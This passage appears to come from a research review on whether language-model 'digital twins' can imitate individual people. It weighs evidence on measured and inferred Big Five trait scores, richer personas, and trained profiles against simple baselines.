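Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025), in *Profile-LLM*, automated the search for a persuasive persona. One language model writes candidate prompts, a second one answers multiple-choice questions about everyday situations under each prompt, and the first then sees the best prompts with their scores and writes new ones. After up to 25 rounds, the system keeps

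best prompt = the prompt *Q* with the highest *S(Q)*

where *S(Q)* measures how often, and how consistently, the model picks answers typical of the trait. For neuroticism, a small Llama model scored 0.16 with no persona, 0.43 with an ordinary description and 0.87 with the optimised prompt. For conscientiousness, the ordinary description was already just as good. Larger models also gained less, because simple descriptions worked well on them.

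This makes a trait as strong as possible, which is rarely the goal when imitating someone. Ruth's twin should score like Ruth, so the search should minimise the distance |*S(Q)* − *t*|, where *t* is her own score on the same questions. Dai and colleagues did not test this, but they found that stopping the search early gave intermediate levels of openness, extraversion and neuroticism, while the other two traits rose sharply almost at once.

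Their results also show that adjectives can be a coarse way to control the strength of a trait. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, picked neurotic answers 32% of the time with no persona, 86% when told to be "a bit" neurotic and 97% when told to be "very" neurotic, so "a bit" produced more than four fifths of the increase that "very" did. For openness, the two wordings gave nearly identical scores.

Li and colleagues tried training instead of prompting. They started from 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with trait scores, reduced each score to "high" or "low", and trained a separate model on each trait. They then used these models to steer another model, word by word, as it wrote replies in everyday conversations. This produced BIG5-CHAT, a set of 100,000 short dialogues, which they used to train two versions of Llama 3.

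Training made the relations between traits more like those in human data and largely removed the personas' exaggerated effect on mathematics performance. With the better of two training methods, the highly neurotic version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 59.4%, about the same as the original model with no persona.

But training did not make the traits more moderate. On a 1-to-5 questionnaire, the larger model averaged 5.0 when prompted for high levels and 1.6 when prompted for low levels, while the same training method gave 5.0 and 1.3. Li and colleagues count the wider gap as a success, but it is worse for imitation, because hardly anyone scores 5.0 and the high-low labels had already left out the middle of the scale, where most people score.

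The labels are also questionable, because they were likely estimated from the text itself. A program trained on the same posts could tell high from low scorers 93.8% of the time, which would equal a correlation of about 0.98 if the groups were evenly split. No method of predicting questionnaire scores from writing comes close to that. If the labels did come from the text, the models learned to write in a way that software would classify as extraverted.

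## Do a person's measured trait scores help a model predict that person?

Measured trait scores help a model predict how people describe themselves on other questionnaires. They add little when it predicts answers to new surveys, and there is almost no evidence that they help it predict choices in laboratory tasks.

Software that infers traits from writing is designed to estimate a person's questionnaire scores, so the benefit of measured scores sets a rough upper limit on the benefit of inferred ones. If an inferred score is linked to a behaviour only through the trait, the correlations multiply, as they do for targeted adverts. Suppose that measured extraversion correlates at 0.30 with volunteering to run events. Inferred scores that correlate with the questionnaire at 0.40 would then correlate with volunteering at only 0.12. The limit is rough because writing may also reveal things that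 the questionnaire misses.

### How well traits predict people's behaviour

Trait scores contain limited information about behaviour, which limits how well even a perfect model can predict from them. When Mischel challenged trait theory in 1968, he pointed out that questionnaire scores rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. Some of his evidence came from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal. A child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another. Elleman and colleagues later found similar correlations for everyday behaviours, from 0.18 to 0.36.

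David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied in 1983 that situations don't predict single acts much better than traits do. They converted the results of famous experiments on social pressure, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, into correlations and got values of about 0.4.

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that the critics should have tried to predict a person's average behavior rather than single acts. A single act, like a single questionnaire item, depends heavily on chance, and averaging many acts cancels out much of that chance. The earlier formula for combining weak cues also applies to acts. If each act correlates with a trait at 0.20, and the acts correlate with one another at 0.10, the average of ten acts correlates with the trait at 0.46 and the average of thirty at 0.55. In 2009, William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher found correlations of this size (0.42 to 0.56) when they pooled 15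 studies in which people repeatedly reported how they were behaving at that moment. The same people also supplied the trait scores, so their general view of themselves may have raised the correlations.

Ruth's extraversion score therefore predicts how sociable she will be over a whole year better than it predicts whether she will run the open day in June. Most tests of digital twins require predicting single answers or choices, which is harder.

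Mischel later came to think that people are consistent in a way that trait scores don't measure. He and Yuichi Shoda described stable "if-then" patterns in children at a summer camp. Two children could get the same trait score for aggression because they were equally aggressive on average, even though one regularly lashed out when other children teased him and the other when an adult told him off.

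### From one questionnaire to nine others

The best evidence that measured traits help comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They used data from 816 people in China who had filled in a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine others, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, coping and resilience. The researchers gave each model one person's 20 answers, in lines such as "You have frequent mood swings: Agree", and told it to fill in the other questionnaires as that person. The models included GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

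The main analysis tested whether scales were correlated in the same way, and as strongly, in simulated people as in real people. For example, people who score high on neuroticism tend to report more stress. The two sets of correlations largely matched, with the human correlations accounting for more than 88% of the variation in the simulated ones.

A model can reproduce the correlations between scales without being right about any particular person. If someone randomly reassigned each simulated person's complete set of answers to a different participant, every correlation between the simulated scales would stay the same, but each participant would have answers simulated for someone else.

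Liu and colleagues report in an appendix that, across people, the predicted scores correlated with the actual ones at 0.37 to 0.44 on average, depending on the model, which is 14% to 20% of the variation. A model that knew nothing about the participants would score about zero, so all of the correlation comes from the Big Five answers. Replacing the 20 answers with a short description that the model had written from them lowered the averages only slightly, to between 0.35 and 0.40. Giving the model both worked slightly better than giving it the answers alone, even though the description contained no new facts about the person.

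This was a favourable test, because several of the target questionnaires measure things closely related to neuroticism. The overlap goes beyond wording, since a program that matched items by similarity of meaning reproduced the correlations between scales much less well. But every score was a self-description, and someone who describes herself gloomily on one questionnaire will probably do the same on the next.

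The models also exaggerated the correlations between scales. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the slope was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 became roughly 0.43. Liu and colleagues attribute this to carelessness and noise in people's questionnaire answers, which weaken the human correlations and are absent from the model's answers. When they corrected the human correlations for unreliability, the slopes fell to about 1.

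There is a simpler reason to expect exaggeration. A prediction that uses only the Big Five has no room for anything else about the person. For the best linear prediction,

correlation of trait with predicted score = correlation of trait with actual score ÷ correlation of predicted with actual score

If neuroticism correlates with actual stress at 0.50, and the prediction correlates with actual stress at 0.70, then neuroticism correlates with predicted stress at 0.71. The study's results fit this account, because a linear regression with a little random noise added, which does no psychological reasoning, also had a slope of 1.55.

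Whatever the cause, simulated people's traits go together more predictably than real people's. The real Joan is anxious but may cope very well, while a simulated Joan tends to have all the other traits that usually go with anxiety. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* describes a similar problem with opinions in the General Social Survey. The personas' beliefs were much more closely linked than real people's, and their assigned characteristics explained far more of the links between beliefs than real people's characteristics did.

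Zhang and Ma had twins answer Big Five items using other information about each person, then tested whether each item was as strongly related to its trait in the twins' answers as in people's. In one dataset, more than half of the items differed significantly, often because they were more strongly related to the trait in the twins' answers than in people's. In a second dataset, fewer than half differed significantly. A twin and its human could therefore both score 3.5 on openness for different reasons, and the two scores would measure slightly different things.

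### Adding Big Five scores to demographic details

A developer usually knows a person's age and occupation already, so it matters what trait scores add. Stojanov tested this by comparing GPT-4o with and without Big Five scores for 177 people who had completed a questionnaire covering 91 psychological constructs.

The trait scores made the personas slightly more like the people they imitated and modestly raised the correlation across people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that the average correlations in Stojanov's study ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on the persona. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

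The largest change was in the spread of the answers. Personas with only demographic details were too much alike, and the Big Five scores went a long way towards fixing that. But variety isn't accuracy. If the personas are right on average, then

average squared error = (people's spread)² + (personas' spread)² − 2 × correlation × people's spread × personas' spread

If the people's spread is 1 and the demographic personas have a spread of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.08 with their humans, the error is 1.17. If trait scores raise the spread to 0.9 and the correlation to 0.29, the error rises to 1.29, even though the personas now distinguish people better. Guessing the average for everybody gives an error of 1. These spreads are invented, but the pattern may explain why Stojanov found that the typical error improved mainly after averaging several answers from each persona. Averaging removes some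 of the model's random variation and keeps any information about the person.

### Do richer personas help?

Peng and colleagues tested how much a profile far longer than five scores helps a model predict a person. They ran 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job. Each twin, a model imitating one person, received more than 500 of that person's earlier answers, including 279 from personality tests.

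Ahn and colleagues reanalysed 133 of these outcomes. They subtracted the average human answer to each question before comparing people's answers with their twins' answers, so a twin got no credit for just giving the typical answer.

| What the model knew about the person | Average correlation across people, Peng and colleagues | Variation between people accounted for, Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
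| Nothing | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| 14 demographic details | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| The full record | 0.197 | 4.44% |

The first correlation differs from zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the differences. The full record raised the correlation by only about 0.05 compared with demographic details, and personality was just one part of that record. Peng and colleagues also tried a summary about a tenth as long, which gave Big Five scores and percentile ranks in place of the separate answers. It did about as well as the full record, so replacing the answers with scores lost little of the small benefit.

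The benefit is real, though. Twins' answers correlated positively with their humans' on 157 of the 164 outcomes. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the twins' answers to other people in the same study, the share of variation they accounted for fell from 4.44% to almost nothing in all 10,000 reassignments.

To find out how much was left to predict, they turned to the original survey behind these twins, in which the same people had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. They split each answer into four parts:

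answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's particular reaction to this question + noise

Suppose the allotment society asks its members to rate a higher plot fee from 0 to 100. The average is 60, and Ruth says 35. Of the 25-point difference, 5 points might come from her tendency to answer below average on most questions, 12 from her objection to this fee in particular, and 8 from having just paid her gas bill.

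After question averages were removed, 38.8% of the variation in answers was noise, 6.4% was people's general tendencies, and 54.8% was their reactions to particular questions. Most of the stable variation therefore came from those particular reactions, which fits Mischel and Shoda's if-then patterns. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the particular reactions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the particular reactions, so much of that variation is predictable.

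A trait profile can help a model predict a particular reaction only if the traits are relevant to the question. Low extraversion might explain why Ruth dislikes the idea of a summer party, but it doesn't explain her view of the plot fee.

Ahn and colleagues also compared the twins with a simple baseline, which predicted that each person would give the average of other people's answers. The baseline was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers have rarely made this comparison. Among 52 studies that used simulated answers, Ahn and colleagues found six that checked them against each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline.

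Training on people's answers did not solve the problem either. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its responses rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its recovery of particular reactions fell by more than half. As in Stojanov's study, the spread of the answers was a poor indicator of whether they matched the right people.

Longer personas can make predictions worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026), models predicted whether brands' Twitter posts and marketing emails would get high or low engagement. Models given personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.80% of the time on average. With detailed profiles of a brand's ideal customer, they were right 52.66% of the time when a model had generated the profiles and 50.74% when experts had defined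 them. The models' internal representations of different personas also became more alike as the researchers added attributes.

That result is evidence that more detail isn't always better, but we can conclude little from it about measured traits, because the customer profiles described imagined types of people and the models had to predict how a whole audience would respond. If the profiles were wrong, more detail could only make the predictions worse.

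In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia (2026) gave language models personas based on real people from a long-running Dutch survey panel. Each persona contained the person's background and survey answers from before 2023, and the models had to predict that person's later answers. The personas brought the models closer to the overall distribution of answers, but their ability to predict individuals remained limited. They worked best on questions that most people answer alike and worst for rare or subjective answers, where a persona would be most useful.

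### Choices in the laboratory

The largest test of personal information comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Language models read the transcripts and assigned a probability to each response. The researchers scored them by

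score = −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual response)

Lower is better. If a model gives a 50% probability to the button Ruth presses, it scores 0.69, and at 60% it scores 0.51.

In one condition, each transcript began with a short mock interview that gave the participant's details, such as "What is your age?" followed by "35". The benefit, measured as an effect size *d* (the improvement in the score divided by its standard deviation), ranged from −0.02 for a small Llama model to 0.02 for a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.02 means a randomly chosen prediction made with the personal details beats one made without them 50.6% of the time.

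This test covers more than traits, because the details included age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire statements wherever the original experiment had recorded them. The other details in the average could have diluted the effect of a useful trait score.

Trait scores are also of little use in some of the experiments. In one task, people decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "westscheme" were English words, and knowing how extraverted someone is doesn't help predict their answers. Each transcript also includes the person's earlier choices in the session, so after fifty gambles, a model may have learned more about someone's appetite for risk than it could from any questionnaire.

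But irrelevant details can't be the whole explanation. Binz and colleagues repeated the analysis on experiments about how behaviour develops with age, where age is known to matter, and the benefit was still negligible. The models apparently failed to use relevant information. These were open models with at most about 70 billion weights, so stronger ones might do better. Training a model to be a helpful assistant made its predictions of human behaviour worse, and this effect was larger than that of any personal details, with an average *d* of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions.

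Zhang and Ma's results on 17 decision tasks are consistent with this, although their twins had the full survey record. On about half of the tasks, the twins matched their own humans no better than random answers could. One reason is that the twins answered too rationally to differ much from one another. In a scenario about accepting a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse, but in five of the six models only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did. If nearly every twin accepts, trait scores can't help identify the people who would refuse. The remaining model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, also reproduced 11 of 16 known human biases, while the others reproduced five to seven. Some of this weakness may therefore be specific to certain models.

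### Why the kind of question matters

The studies used different people, models and profiles, so their correlations are not directly comparable. Still, they show a plausible pattern, in which measured traits are most useful when the new question resembles the questionnaire used to measure them. If someone agrees that she has frequent mood swings, a model can largely predict her answer to a question about anxiety, but it has almost no evidence of how she would divide ten pounds with a stranger. Models also tend to describe a trait without acting on it, which further weakens their predictions of behaviour.

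Comparisons within a single study are better evidence because the people and the model stay the same. In the survey with repeated answers, Ahn and colleagues separated ten questions about support for policies from 29 others. After subtracting the question averages, the model's predictions of particular reactions accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people on the policy questions and 0.4% on the others, although people's reactions were almost as stable on the others. The twins' records included political party and ideology, which bear directly on support for a policy.

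In their new studies, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes and higher ones for outcomes related to personality, conflict and helping others. Correlations were also lower when one answer was more socially acceptable than another, apparently because the twins tended to give the more acceptable answer regardless of their profile.

Zhang and Ma had twins answer the same Big Five items from the full record, from only the parts most related to the Big Five, or from demographic details. The related parts worked nearly as well as the full record, and sometimes better, while demographic details worked worse. For a developer, this means a few facts closely related to the question help more than hundreds of unrelated ones.

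Models also leave some relevant information unused. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the same records the twins had received. It accounted for 9.00% of the variation between people in Peng and colleagues' studies, about twice the language model's 4.44%, and for 15.35% in the original survey, about three times the language model's 5.28%. Although the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, the comparison shows that uninformative profiles aren't the only reason for the weak results.

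If Big Five scores are too weakly related to economic choices to predict them well, a profile based on economic choices might predict them better. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, tested this with classic economic games. They gave GPT-4.1 profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and searched for the one that best reproduced a given player's past choices. Because these levels are fitted to choices rather than measured as traits, a "4" for risk aversion needn't match what the player would say on a questionnaire.

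The researchers then used each profile to predict the same player's choice in a game they had not used for fitting. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine learning model trained on other people's choices in that game, compared with 1.43 times for copying a randomly chosen player's choice. In a separate comparison, the economic traits fitted players' choices better than the Big Five did.

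This suggests that a short profile can help predict a person's choice when it is drawn from similar choices. But copying a random player is a weak baseline. If choices in the games followed a bell curve, predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of about 1.01 on the same scale, lower than the profiles' 1.11. Real choices in such games bunch at particular values, so the true figure could be quite different. The researchers also picked the best number of traits for each game after seeing the results, which makes the profiles look somewhat better than they would in practice.

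## Do profiles inferred from a person's writing improve the imitation?

No experiment has yet shown that trait scores inferred from someone's writing help a model predict what that person will do. Profiles have improved results when software learned to write them for one particular prediction, but those profiles look quite different from five trait scores. Two theoretical arguments suggest inferred traits should add little, and show when traits might add more.

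### A profile holds no more than its text

If software computes Ruth's profile from her forum posts alone, the profile can't contain information about her that the posts lack. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

information in the profile about her behaviour ≤ information in the posts about her behaviour

"Information" here means how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal reader also gains nothing from adding the profile to the posts, because the profile contains only part of the information already in the posts.

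Suppose that the 100 members of the allotment society fall into four equal groups according to how they write.

| Posts | Members | Would help run the open day |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty, mostly about events | 25 | 20 |
| Chatty, mostly about plants | 25 | 10 |
| Quiet, mostly about events | 25 | 15 |
| Quiet, mostly about plants | 25 | 5 |

A reader who makes full use of the posts predicts that the members who write about events will help and the others won't, and is right about 70 people. A reader who has only a profile, which records just whether someone is chatty or quiet, is right about 60. A reader with both is still right about 70.

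The inequality assumes that the software's only information about Ruth comes from her posts. If it also uses her age or job, the profile may contain information that isn't in her posts. The claim that a profile can't improve predictions also assumes that the model making the predictions can process all the posts and use them perfectly.

Real models often can't make full use of a person's writing. Ten years of email may not fit into a prompt, and a model may overlook the one message that matters. Such oversights may be why Liu and colleagues' models did slightly better when given a description of someone's questionnaire answers along with the answers. In the example, a model that fails to use the posts and guesses at random is correct for 50 people, so the crude profile would raise its score to 60. The software that writes the profile may also interpret the writing better than the model imitating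 Ruth, because a tool trained on thousands of other people's writing and questionnaires has learned how language relates to traits.

### Errors multiply

A profile also has to produce a better imitation than using no profile. If inferred extraversion has a correlation of 0.4 with true extraversion, and true extraversion has a correlation of 0.3 with volunteering, multiplying the two as in the previous section gives a correlation of 0.12 between the inferred score and volunteering, which accounts for 1.4% of the variation. If half of the members volunteer and scores follow a bell curve, someone who knows only a member's inferred score can guess correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who knows their true score. An experiment that observed one choice per person would need about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12.

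The calculation assumes that the relations are linear and that the inferred score is connected to volunteering only through extraversion. The second assumption can easily fail. If Ruth wrote enthusiastically about running last year's open day, the software may raise her extraversion score, and the same posts are direct evidence that she volunteers. The full formula is

correlation = a × b + p × √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

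where *a* is the correlation between inferred and true trait, *b* is the correlation between trait and behaviour, and *p* is the correlation that remains between inferred score and behaviour among people with the same true trait. If *p* is only 0.10, the total rises from 0.12 to 0.21.

Using published correlations can also make the result too low, because most of them involve questionnaire scores, which measure the trait imperfectly. If the questionnaire correlates with the trait at 0.75, as estimated earlier from friends' ratings, and its errors are unrelated to the inferred score and the behaviour, then those errors lower both correlations by a factor of 0.75, and their product by 0.75². Correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 with the questionnaire would then imply a link of 0.12 ÷ 0.75² = 0.21 between inferred score and behaviour.

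Even a correlation of 0.21 is weak, so the model must not rely on it too heavily. At a correlation of 0.12, the best prediction moves by 0.12 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the inferred score, which lowers the average squared error from 1.00 to 0.99. If the model treats the inferred score as the true one, it moves its prediction by 0.30 instead, and the error rises to 1.02, slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone. This can easily happen, because models tend to exaggerate the traits they are given. Models also often fail to use better information. Binz and colleagues found that personal details from the original experiments hardly improved predictions.

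The two arguments apply to different comparisons. Multiplied errors limit how much a profile can improve on an empty prompt, while the information argument concerns whether it can improve on the writing it came from. An experiment needs both baselines because a profile can beat an empty prompt without beating the original writing. Di Cursi and colleagues gave models people's posts or their measured scores, but did not test scores inferred from the posts.

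### Researchers facing a new problem

The most direct test of inferred traits comes from *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected papers by 217 prominent AI researchers and tested whether models could approach a new research problem as each of them had. The main tests covered 100 researchers, with about 19 first-author papers each. Ten PhD students had sorted these papers by hand.

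The team set aside each researcher's papers on that researcher's most recent topic, which were typically about two years newer than the rest. A model read the background from one of these papers and had to propose an approach and a solution. Because the topic was new, the model could not succeed just by repeating the researcher's old methods.

GPT-5.1 scored an author from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits, based on the introductions of two of the author's earlier papers. Its instructions prohibited any mention of the research field or specific techniques. The scores then went into a smaller model's prompt. A high conscientiousness score, for example, implied a preference for rigorous validation.

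GPT-5-nano rated each proposal on a five-point scale for how similar it was to the real paper and how well it matched five of the researcher's habits: their basic premises, strategy, logic, vocabulary and avoidance of methods they had criticised. In the table, the habit rating is the average of those five ratings, and word overlap is ROUGE-1, which measures the single words a proposal shares with the real paper.

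| What the model received | Llama 3.1: habits | Llama 3.1: similarity to real paper | Llama 3.1: word overlap | Qwen 3: habits | Qwen 3: similarity to real paper | Qwen 3: word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the researcher | 3.09 | 3.22 | 22.1 | 3.52 | 3.41 | 23.1 |
| Another researcher's papers | 2.88 | 2.94 | 23.1 | 3.36 | 3.19 | 22.0 |
| The researcher's earlier papers | 3.12 | 3.13 | 24.1 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 22.1 |
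| Inferred traits | 3.21 | 3.21 | 21.7 | 3.64 | 3.42 | 21.6 |
| Guidance on the researcher's thinking | 3.33 | 3.24 | 19.4 | 3.97 | 3.64 | 20.9 |

Inferred traits raised most of the habit ratings a little compared with the researcher's earlier papers alone. The largest gains were in strategy for Llama 3.1 (from 3.23 to 3.35) and logic for Qwen 3 (from 3.45 to 3.66). Llama 3.1's gain of 0.12 equals one extra point on about one proposal in eight. Qwen 3 got slightly worse at avoiding methods the researcher had criticised, and word overlap fell for both models.

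However, the proposals based on inferred traits were no more similar to the real papers (3.21 and 3.42) than those from models given no information about the researcher (3.22 and 3.41). Similarity to the real paper is this study's closest measure of persona fidelity, because it compares the proposal with what the researcher actually did.

The trait prompt may not have included the earlier papers. On similarity and, for Llama, word overlap, its results are much closer to those of the empty prompt than to those of the prompt with the papers. If the papers were left out, the experiment compares a profile with its source text and doesn't show what a profile adds to that text.

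Either way, the gain in habit ratings doesn't contradict the information argument. Two introductions, at roughly 600 word fragments each, fit easily into a prompt. But GPT-5.1 is much stronger than the two models that wrote the proposals, which have about eight billion weights each, and it may have detected things in the papers that they would have missed.

### The missing control and the model as judge

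Gu and colleagues included a control with another researcher's papers, but none with another researcher's trait scores, so it is unclear whether it mattered whose traits the model received. Telling a model that the author is highly conscientious may make it write a more careful proposal, which could earn a better rating for almost any scientist. Prominent AI researchers may also have similar inferred scores, since most published introductions make the writer sound organised and curious. Nobody compared the scores with questionnaires, so they may not describe the researchers correctly.

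The control with another researcher's papers shows the same problem as the news experiment by Romanova and colleagues. Using a researcher's own papers instead of someone else's improved the average habit rating by 0.24 points for Llama and 0.19 for Qwen, but the improvement over an empty prompt was only 0.04 for each model. Most of the apparent benefit arose because irrelevant papers made the ratings worse.

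More seriously, the habit ratings seem to reward good proposals whether or not they resemble the researcher's thinking. GPT-5.1 averaged 4.18 on the five habits with no information about the researcher, while Llama 3.1 averaged 3.71 even when given the real paper's motivation and core idea. If the ratings measured only resemblance to the researcher, GPT-5.1 should not have scored higher.

The ratings also favour the guidance condition because the judge scored the same five things that the method tried to match. The method started with the trait-based draft, searched the researcher's earlier papers for missing details and then rewrote the draft to match a description of the researcher's premises, strategy, logic, vocabulary and dislikes. The high habit ratings are therefore weak evidence that it captured how someone thinks. The increase in Qwen's similarity to the real papers, from 3.42 with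 traits to 3.64 with guidance, is more convincing because that rating does not use the five categories. For Llama, the increase was only 0.03.

Word overlap is a poor substitute for the judge. Training one Llama model on everyone's papers, with a written profile to identify each author, raised word overlap to 28.0 but lowered the average habit rating to 2.98. A model can use a researcher's words to propose something the researcher never would, or make the right proposal in different words.

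People would be better judges, and three senior PhD students rated some of the proposals, though none from the trait condition. When GPT-5.1 had the researcher's earlier papers, the students judged that it carried over the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases and simply imitated past research in 51%. They agreed with one another only moderately, but such a low success rate suggests that the model was far from solving the task without traits.

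### Traits, situations and group results

One possible reason for weak results is that a prompt with fixed traits leaves the model to work out in one step how those traits apply to a particular situation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) split this task into three steps in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*. Their system, SPIN, is based on Mischel and Shoda's theory that people show stable "if-then" patterns.

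1. The model reads a participant's profile, without seeing the task, and infers scores for five traits, such as sensitivity to fairness. It also writes rules about what triggers certain behaviour and how strongly.
2. It reads the traits, the rules and the situation, but not the original profile, and estimates the participant's state of mind, including trust and inner conflict.
3. It makes the decision from that state of mind and the task alone.

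If SPIN were simulating Ruth, it might infer that she dislikes unfairness, then that she feels suspicious because another player has just cheated her, and finally that she will refuse to cooperate.

Deng and colleagues tested the system on two classic sets of experiments. One included games in which people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger, sometimes knowing what the stranger had chosen. The other asked students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought other students were. For most results, the score was

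score = 1 − |simulated group's result − human group's result| ÷ range of the scale

If 60% of real participants and 70% of simulated ones cooperate, the score is 0.90. The table shows the average over both sets of experiments.

| Model | Best ordinary prompt | SPIN without the trait step | Full SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.823 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
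| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.770 | 0.848 | 0.869 |
| Qwen 3.5-max | 0.750 | 0.798 | 0.821 |

SPIN beat every ordinary prompt, including ones that gave the model a life story and asked it to reason first, but it used more computation than some of the prompts it beat. The trait step raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03. Removing the step that estimates a state of mind lowered it by more, 0.04 to 0.06. This suggests that interpreting the situation matters at least as much as describing the person.

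None of this shows that SPIN can imitate Ruth. The scores compare groups, not individuals, and the system started from short participant profiles, not from people's writing. In five published examples, every participant had the same trait scores for sensitivity to fairness (0.7), sensitivity to norms (0.8) and reciprocity (0.6), and the other two traits varied by at most 0.15. Trait scores this similar can barely distinguish one participant from another. The researchers say that the method doesn't guarantee a faithful simulation of individuals.

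*PersonaForge* (2026) ran a related test in longer conversations, removing different parts of the prompt for 40 simulated users whose personalities came from the 16-type Myers-Briggs system. Personality traits, human flaws and behaviour settings were partly interchangeable, but the paper calls connected memory "irreplaceable". These personalities did not come from anyone's writing, so the result concerns how prompts work rather than how accurate inferred traits are.

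### Profiles trained for one prediction

The best results for inferred profiles come from software that learns to write them by checking whether they improve the imitation. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and mark any comment that changed their mind. The model plays the poster and predicts whether a given comment changed their mind.

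The dataset contains 1,676 posts by 1,326 people, each with at least 15 earlier posts or comments. The system works as follows:

1. One model reads the new post and writes a question about its author, such as whether they value personal freedom over collective benefit in healthcare.
2. A search program uses the question to find five relevant items in the author's history.
3. Another model summarises these in a few bullet points about what might persuade the author.
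4. A predictor model reads the profile, the post and the comment, and answers yes or no.

The researchers had the summarising model write 16 profiles from the same material and checked how well the predictor did with each. They then trained the summarising model to prefer the profiles that had led to better predictions, so nobody had to write an ideal profile. They trained the question-writing model in a similar way, rewarding questions that found useful items. No author appeared in both the training and test data, so the system was tested on new people.

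The table shows results for three predictors, with F1 followed by AUC in each cell. AUC is the chance that the predictor rates a comment that changed the author's mind above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the predictor received about the author | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.346, 0.568 | 0.328, 0.654 | 0.253, 0.642 |
| Retrieved posts and comments | 0.295, 0.542 | 0.418, 0.664 | 0.132, 0.631 |
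| General summary of the full history | 0.324, 0.597 | 0.406, 0.662 | 0.113, 0.621 |
| Trained profile | 0.400, 0.616 | 0.466, 0.683 | 0.279, 0.630 |

The trained profile gave the highest F1 for all three predictors and the highest AUC for the two Llama models. For GPT-4o mini, AUC was slightly lower with the profile than with no information. F1 depends on how often a model answers yes, while AUC depends only on how it ranks the comments, so GPT-4o mini may have answered yes more often without getting better at recognising persuasive comments. Even for the larger Llama model, the profile improved AUC by only about three percentage points.

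These results show how a profile can work better than the text it came from, in this case by discarding material that the model handled badly. The predictors made poor use of the raw history, and adding more of it often made their predictions worse. The larger Llama model's F1 was 0.370 when it received the author's ten latest posts and comments, but 0.261 when it received the latest 500.

With the same search method, replacing the retrieved posts with a summary from an untrained summariser helped the smaller Llama model but hurt the larger one. The smaller model's F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.389, while the larger model's fell from 0.418 to 0.393. This fits the information argument, since a model that is worse at extracting information from posts has more to gain from a summary.

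Park and colleagues also tried the method on two other tasks with the smaller Llama model. Accuracy on survey questions rose from 43.5% to 53.1%, but the history there was the person's answers to other questions, not their writing. F1 for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer rose only from 0.575 to 0.588. On both tasks, general summaries of the whole history did worse than no information.

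### How a trained profile differs from trait scores

Suppose a developer wants to predict whether an argument will change Ruth's mind about a higher plot fee. A Big Five profile might include an agreeableness score of 3.4, while a trained profile might describe her as distrusting the committee's spending plans but usually giving way when someone shows her the accounts.

| | Big Five profile | Trained profile |
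|---|---|---|
| Content | Five scores | A few statements about values, experience and reasoning |
| Changes with the question | No | Yes |
| Standard for a good profile | Agreement with a questionnaire | Better predictions by a particular model |
| Use for another question | Same profile | New profile |

In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, most of the stable variation between people came from their reactions to particular questions. Unlike an agreeableness score, a statement about Ruth's attitude to the committee can capture such a reaction.

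The persuasion study also sorted the statements in its trained profiles into five kinds, one of which was personality traits, and compared changes in each kind's frequency with changes in accuracy. No kind helped consistently. With the smaller Llama model, for example, statements about how the author thinks were associated with better predictions for political posts that made a value judgement, but with worse ones for similar posts about social and moral questions. This is evidence against using the same set of traits for every question, although it does not show that personality is useless.

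However, a trained profile may help for reasons that have little to do with the person. The three predictors differed almost completely in which parts of an author's history were useful to them. On average, only about 1.3 of the five most useful items for one predictor were also in the top five for another, and the rank correlations were close to zero. If an old comment reveals what persuades its author, it should help more than one model. Part of the difference may be noise, since the researchers estimated each item's usefulness from just nine profiles. But some profiles may work mainly by steering a particular model towards better answers.

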